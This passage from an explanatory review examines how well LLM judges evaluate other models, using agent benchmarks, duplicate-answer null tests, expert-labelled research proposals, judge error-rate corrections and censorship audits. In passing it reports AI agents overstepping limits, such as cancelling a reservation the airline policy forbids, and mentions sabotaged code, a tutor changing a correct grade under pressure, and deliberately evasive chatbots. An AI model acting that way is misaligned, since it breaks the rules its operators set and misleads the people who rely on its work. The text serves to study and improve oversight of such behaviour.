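Both figures largely reflect the fact that the judge passed about 95% of the conversations. A judge that passed conversations at random at that rate would agree with itself about 90% of the time. A judge that passed every conversation would have matched the benchmark's scoring on 53.4% of them, almost as often as the actual judge did.

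When the judge and the benchmark's scoring disagreed, the judge was nearly always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark's scoring failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark's scoring passed. In one of those 929 conversations, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely.

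To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 of the conversations. They could see the policy, the transcript and the changes to the database, but not the evaluators' verdicts or the expected outcome. The benchmark's scoring matched their labels an estimated 81.8% of the time, and the judge's verdicts 58.4%. When two pass-or-fail evaluators disagree, exactly one matches the label, so these figures imply that the people agreed with the benchmark in about 77% of the disagreements. The judge detected about 8% of the failures.

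The benchmark's scoring also made mistakes, failing an estimated 20% of the conversations that the people considered correct. It can also miss policy violations during a conversation. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues' study of the same airline tasks, in which 8 to 17% of the database changes broke the policy even though the final state was as expected.

Im emphasises 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that it should have withheld. The judge passed all 11, and the write check caught all 11. The write check could hardly have failed here, because Im counted a conversation in this group only if an unexpected change had occurred, which is exactly what the check looks for. A fairer comparison uses all 53 conversations in which the people judged the agent's decision about changing the database to be wrong, including changes that it should have made but didn't. The GPT-4.1-mini judges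 caught 6 to 9 of these. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better:

| Evaluator | Wrong decisions caught, of 53 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 40 | 9 |
| Write check | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 51 | 40 |

The policy made Sol much stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones. Similarly, Casanova and colleagues' definitions of toxicity changed how many messages the models flagged far more than they changed the models' accuracy.

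Program outcomes are useful only for behaviour that leaves a record. An agent that sabotages code and a tutor that changes a correct grade because a student complains both leave one. Flattery in an ordinary conversation leaves only the text. Somebody also has to write the expected outcome that the record is compared with. If a language model wrote it, the test would again depend on that model's assumptions, even though a program did the scoring.

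### Two copies of the same answer

In a null case, there is nothing to find, so any finding is an error. Heap and colleagues' random networks were null cases for feature labels. For judges that compare two answers, the simplest null case is a pair of identical answers, where any preference is an error. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) names this error after the small current a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

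The researchers took 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a benchmark where each task has answers labelled as better or worse. For each task, the judge compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself and with a worse answer of similar length. The neutral instructions were to choose the better answer, while the strict ones set a higher bar for declaring a winner. The main study used the first two judges in the table, and the researchers later repeated the test on the other two.

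| Judge | Preferred a duplicate (neutral / strict) | Chose the better answer (neutral / strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 / 0 of 102 | 82.4% / 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 / 0 of 102 | 87.3% / 79.4% |
| Qwen3.8 | 0 / 0 of 102 | 90.7% / 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 / 0 of 102 | 89.2% / 86.8% |

An error that doesn't appear in 102 tries could still have a true rate of 2.9%. At that rate, the error would be absent from all 102 tries 5% of the time (0.971¹⁰² ≈ 0.05).

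The second column of results matters because a judge that called every comparison a tie would score perfectly on duplicates but be useless. Qwen2.5-32B called more ties under strict instructions. Over 204 comparisons between a better and a worse answer, its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16, but its ties rose from 1 to 67. Usami and colleagues therefore require a judge to pass both tests.

Exact copies are also an easy case. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B called all 40 pairs of identical texts a tie. It then judged 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements, seeing each pair in both orders, and picked a winner every time. In 58 of the 60 pairs, it chose the same position, first or second, both times, so its preferred answer changed when the order was swapped. The test with identical texts had not revealed this problem.

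However, two differently worded answers may not be equally good. Usami and colleagues avoided this problem by using computer programs. They wrote 96 small tasks, each with a limited set of possible inputs, and ran two differently written solutions to each task on every input to confirm that their outputs always matched. This established that the pairs were true null cases without relying on a model's or a person's opinion. Three newer judges called all 96 pairs a tie, in both orders and under both sets of instructions.

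A judge that passes both tests can still be poor at a particular kind of task. On 485 further tasks, Qwen3.5-35B never preferred a duplicate. Under strict instructions, it chose the better answer in 79.7% of comparisons overall, but in only 37.7% on tasks that required following an instruction precisely.

A judge can also give duplicates identical scores while using the wrong definition of a trait. If its definition of sycophancy is gushing praise, it will give two copies of a sycophantic answer with a cool tone the same low score. A more useful null case for sycophancy would add friendly phrases to an answer that corrects a user's mistake, which should leave the score unchanged. But when the two answers differ, someone has to decide which differences should not matter. This test assumes that friendliness is not part of sycophancy, whereas Rehani and colleagues' scale counts excitement as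 one of its three facets.

### Asking experts about research proposals

Many traits have no program outcome, and people are the only other source of evidence for them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied the choice between proposals for AI safety research, a task where people's judgement is hard to replace and also hard to rely on.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They rated alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference is the label.

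To estimate how well people would match the labels, Baig and colleagues compared them with scores from researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the labeller. The scores agreed with the labels on 77% of the pairs. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

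Fable's 60% is weak evidence of ability. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. If all 19 models had preferences unrelated to the researchers' and to one another's, the best score could still be expected to be about 60%. Fable's score did rise from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it reached 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. But these results come from the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent confirmation.

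Some of the models' errors seem to come from applying a different standard from the researchers'. The models saw the researchers' rubric, which included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications seemed to rest on that question. Fable matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, Fable matched only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs, compared with the 9 expected from guessing. It may therefore have preferred the wrong proposals quite consistently on those pairs. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

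Other studies of research ideas reached different conclusions. *LigBench* (2026) reports substantial agreement between a model judge and AI researchers with PhD-level training on 100 randomly chosen pairs. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), judge models' rankings of proposals agreed less with a human panel's than individual reviewers' rankings did, even where the models' scores were close to the panel's. TASTE's figures may be low because Opus 4.6 had already filtered its own proposals, keeping those it rated best. The remaining proposals would differ less in the qualities that models detect, so the researchers would be choosing between them largely on other grounds.

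### How good a standard are the experts?

Before the discussions, TASTE's researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, counted regardless of confidence, where guessing would give 50%. The 77% figure therefore applies only to pairs on which somebody had a strong and clear preference. On typical pairs of these proposals, the experts had hardly any shared opinion for a model to match.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix these problems. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Disagreements of this last kind may have no correct answer for a judge to find.

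The researchers also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

Imperfect labels also lower the score that a perfect judge would get. Suppose that each pair has a correct answer, and that two researchers are each right with probability *p* and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

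*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77

This gives *p* ≈ 0.87, so a judge that was always right would match only about 87% of the labels. If the researchers' errors are correlated, the labels are less accurate than that. This is plausible because all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and may have learned the same views about which research is worthwhile. People can share mistaken ideas, as models can, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the models.

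Experts agree much more on concrete questions. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI models that control robots respond to danger, two experts checked 400 responses for things such as whether the model had identified the source of the risk. Cohen's kappa was between 0.97 and 1.00 on every check. Im's annotators judged whether an agent had followed the policy, and at first they agreed on only 65% of conversations. Their agreement rose to 74.2% after they decided to judge only the final result and ignore mistakes that the agent had corrected. Narrowing a question can make people's answers more consistent, but the labels then measure something narrower. Annotators using a sycophancy rubric that covered only whether the answer repeats a false claim would probably agree very often but miss most sycophancy.

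A high percentage of agreement can also be misleading. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when to ask before acting, two reviewers agreed about the correctness of 95.5% of 200 actions. But one had marked 197 of them correct and the other 192, so they would have agreed on about 94.6% by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17. They mostly disagreed about which actions were incorrect, and a test of an agent's mistakes depends on identifying those actions reliably.

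Average agreement between models and people also doesn't show where the models need checking. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) had 17 small open models rate 1,600 news summaries that people had already rated for coherence, consistency with the source and two other qualities. Estimates of each summary's overall quality based on the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.37 with those based on people's ratings. To measure how hard each item was to judge, the researchers calculated how far its ratings differed from a statistical model's predictions, which accounted for the summary's quality and each rater's strictness. The correlation between people and models on this measure was only 0.09. Models had more trouble judging consistency, while people had more trouble judging coherence.

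The correlation may be low partly because eight people's ratings give only a rough measure of how hard each item is. If the true correlation is also low, auditors who ask people to review only the cases on which the judge models disagree will miss many of the judges' errors. Having people check a random sample of the remaining cases would at least show how common those errors are.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

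Human labels on a sample can be used to correct a judge's results on everything else. An audit usually reports a rate, such as the share of answers that are sycophantic. The correction needs two facts about the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of truly sycophantic answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

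observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true rate from a judge's observed rate, sensitivity and specificity. If a judge flags 12% of a target's answers, with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.80, the estimated true rate is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. If the judge's sensitivity is only 0.60 for another target with the same observed rate and specificity, the estimate is 0.07 / 0.55, or 12.7%.

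Auditors therefore have to check the judge separately for each target. A judge that overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, as GPT-5 seemed to do with code, will be less sensitive when the target is a related model. Suppose it flags 12% of the first target's answers and 11% of the second's. The second would look slightly better, but its corrected rate would be 10.9%, compared with 9.3% for the first.

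Such checks require many labels. If a tenth of answers are sycophantic, labelling 100 answers yields only about ten sycophantic ones from which to estimate sensitivity. Bloom's 40 human-scored transcripts, spread over 12 behaviours, are far too few for this. PERSONA's expert ratings would not transfer, because they concern steered answers. *DelegationBench* used reviewers' labels to correct each model's rate on one measure, and fewer than half of the pairs of models kept their original order. However, it had only 14 to 18 labelled actions per model and reports that the corrected rates are too imprecise to rank the models.

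The correction is also unreliable when the judge is poor. Im's judge had a sensitivity to failures of about 0.08 and a specificity of about 0.97, so the denominator is only about 0.045, and any error in the observed rate grows about 22-fold. In the weighted sample of labelled conversations, the judge marked 5.1% as failures, which the formula correctly converts to 43%. Across all the conversations it marked 4.4% as failures, only 0.7 points lower, but the formula converts this to about 28%, which is 15 points lower.

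Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, developed a method that requires only bounds on the judge's error rates. It uses a small set of answers with both human and judge labels and a much larger set with judge labels only. The method finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all these labels most probable, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within the bounds.

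The method makes better use of human labels but doesn't replace them, because the bounds usually come from human labels too. If people found ten failures and the judge flagged eight of them, Shen and colleagues' default setting would allow a sensitivity between about 0.60 and 0.88. If the judge flagged 80 of 100 failures, the range would shrink to about 0.75 to 0.84.

If the observed rate is 12%, sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.80, and specificity is between 0.93 and 0.97, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 6.8% to 15.8%. Shen and colleagues' method would choose one value from such a range based on how well it fits the labels.

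If the bounds exclude the judge's real error rates, the result is biased, and more data will not fix this. Shen and colleagues show that a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the result (1 − true rate) / (true rate) times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. At a true rate of 10%, that is nine times as much. Auditors of rare behaviour should therefore have people read many answers that do not show it.

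In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best simpler methods, which makes the typical error at most about 5% smaller. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced the squared error by up to about 30%. The benefits were greatest when labels were scarce. The method assumes that every answer comes from the same target, so error rates measured on one model can't simply be reused for another.

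The correction also treats the human labels as correct, so the corrected figure estimates how often these people, using this rubric, would have flagged an answer. If they and the judge apply the same mistaken definition of sycophancy, the judge will appear to have high sensitivity and the correction will not remove the error.

### Comparing models when there is no standard

In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) investigated whether developers make their chatbots evasive about topics that affect the developers' own interests. People disagree about what a neutral answer to a political question would be, so the study had no generally accepted standard to check answers against. Instead, it measured how far one model's answers differ from other models' answers to the same questions.

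GPT-4o wrote the questions, and eight models answered them. In one version of the method, a judge model scores each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored. If *s*ᵢ is the target's score on question *i*, the deviation is

*d*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − (median score of the other models on question *i*)

The target's overall score is the median of these deviations. A second version uses embedding models to measure the average distance between the target's answers and the others'.

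DeepSeek-R1 stood out on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China when accessed from DeepSeek, but not when hosted by Amazon. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about US politics. Meta's own chatbot stood out on 50 questions about Meta, but the openly available Llama 4 model behind it did not.

These paired comparisons are the most convincing part of the study. The two versions of each model are nominally the same network, so the difference probably comes from how the company deploys it. A judge that applies a mistaken definition of censorship could still detect such a difference, as long as it applies the definition the same way to both versions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on varying proportions of DeepSeek's evasive answers, and the measured deviation rose with the proportion, as expected.

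The method cannot detect behaviour that all the models share. If eight models flatter users equally, each has a deviation of zero, because subtracting the other models' scores removes the common part, as it also does in measures of self-preference. A model can also stand out because it is the only one that behaves well. If seven models flattered users and one did not, embedding distance would single out the honest one, and people would have to read the answers to see why it differed.

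The result also depends on which models are compared. Arbabi and Kerschbaum note that most of their models came from Western developers, and that a set of Eastern models might have produced a different result for DeepSeek. The median in the judge's version can also hide behaviour limited to a minority of questions. A model that dodged 40 of 100 questions and otherwise scored the same as its peers would have an overall deviation of zero, although the average distance between embeddings could still reveal the evasion.

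The method also can't test a topic until someone suspects it. Arbabi and Kerschbaum took their topics from news reports about the chatbots, which are evidence from outside the models, but they used GPT-4o to turn the topics into questions. If GPT-4o left out part of a topic, none of the answers would cover that part, and comparing the answers could not reveal the omission.
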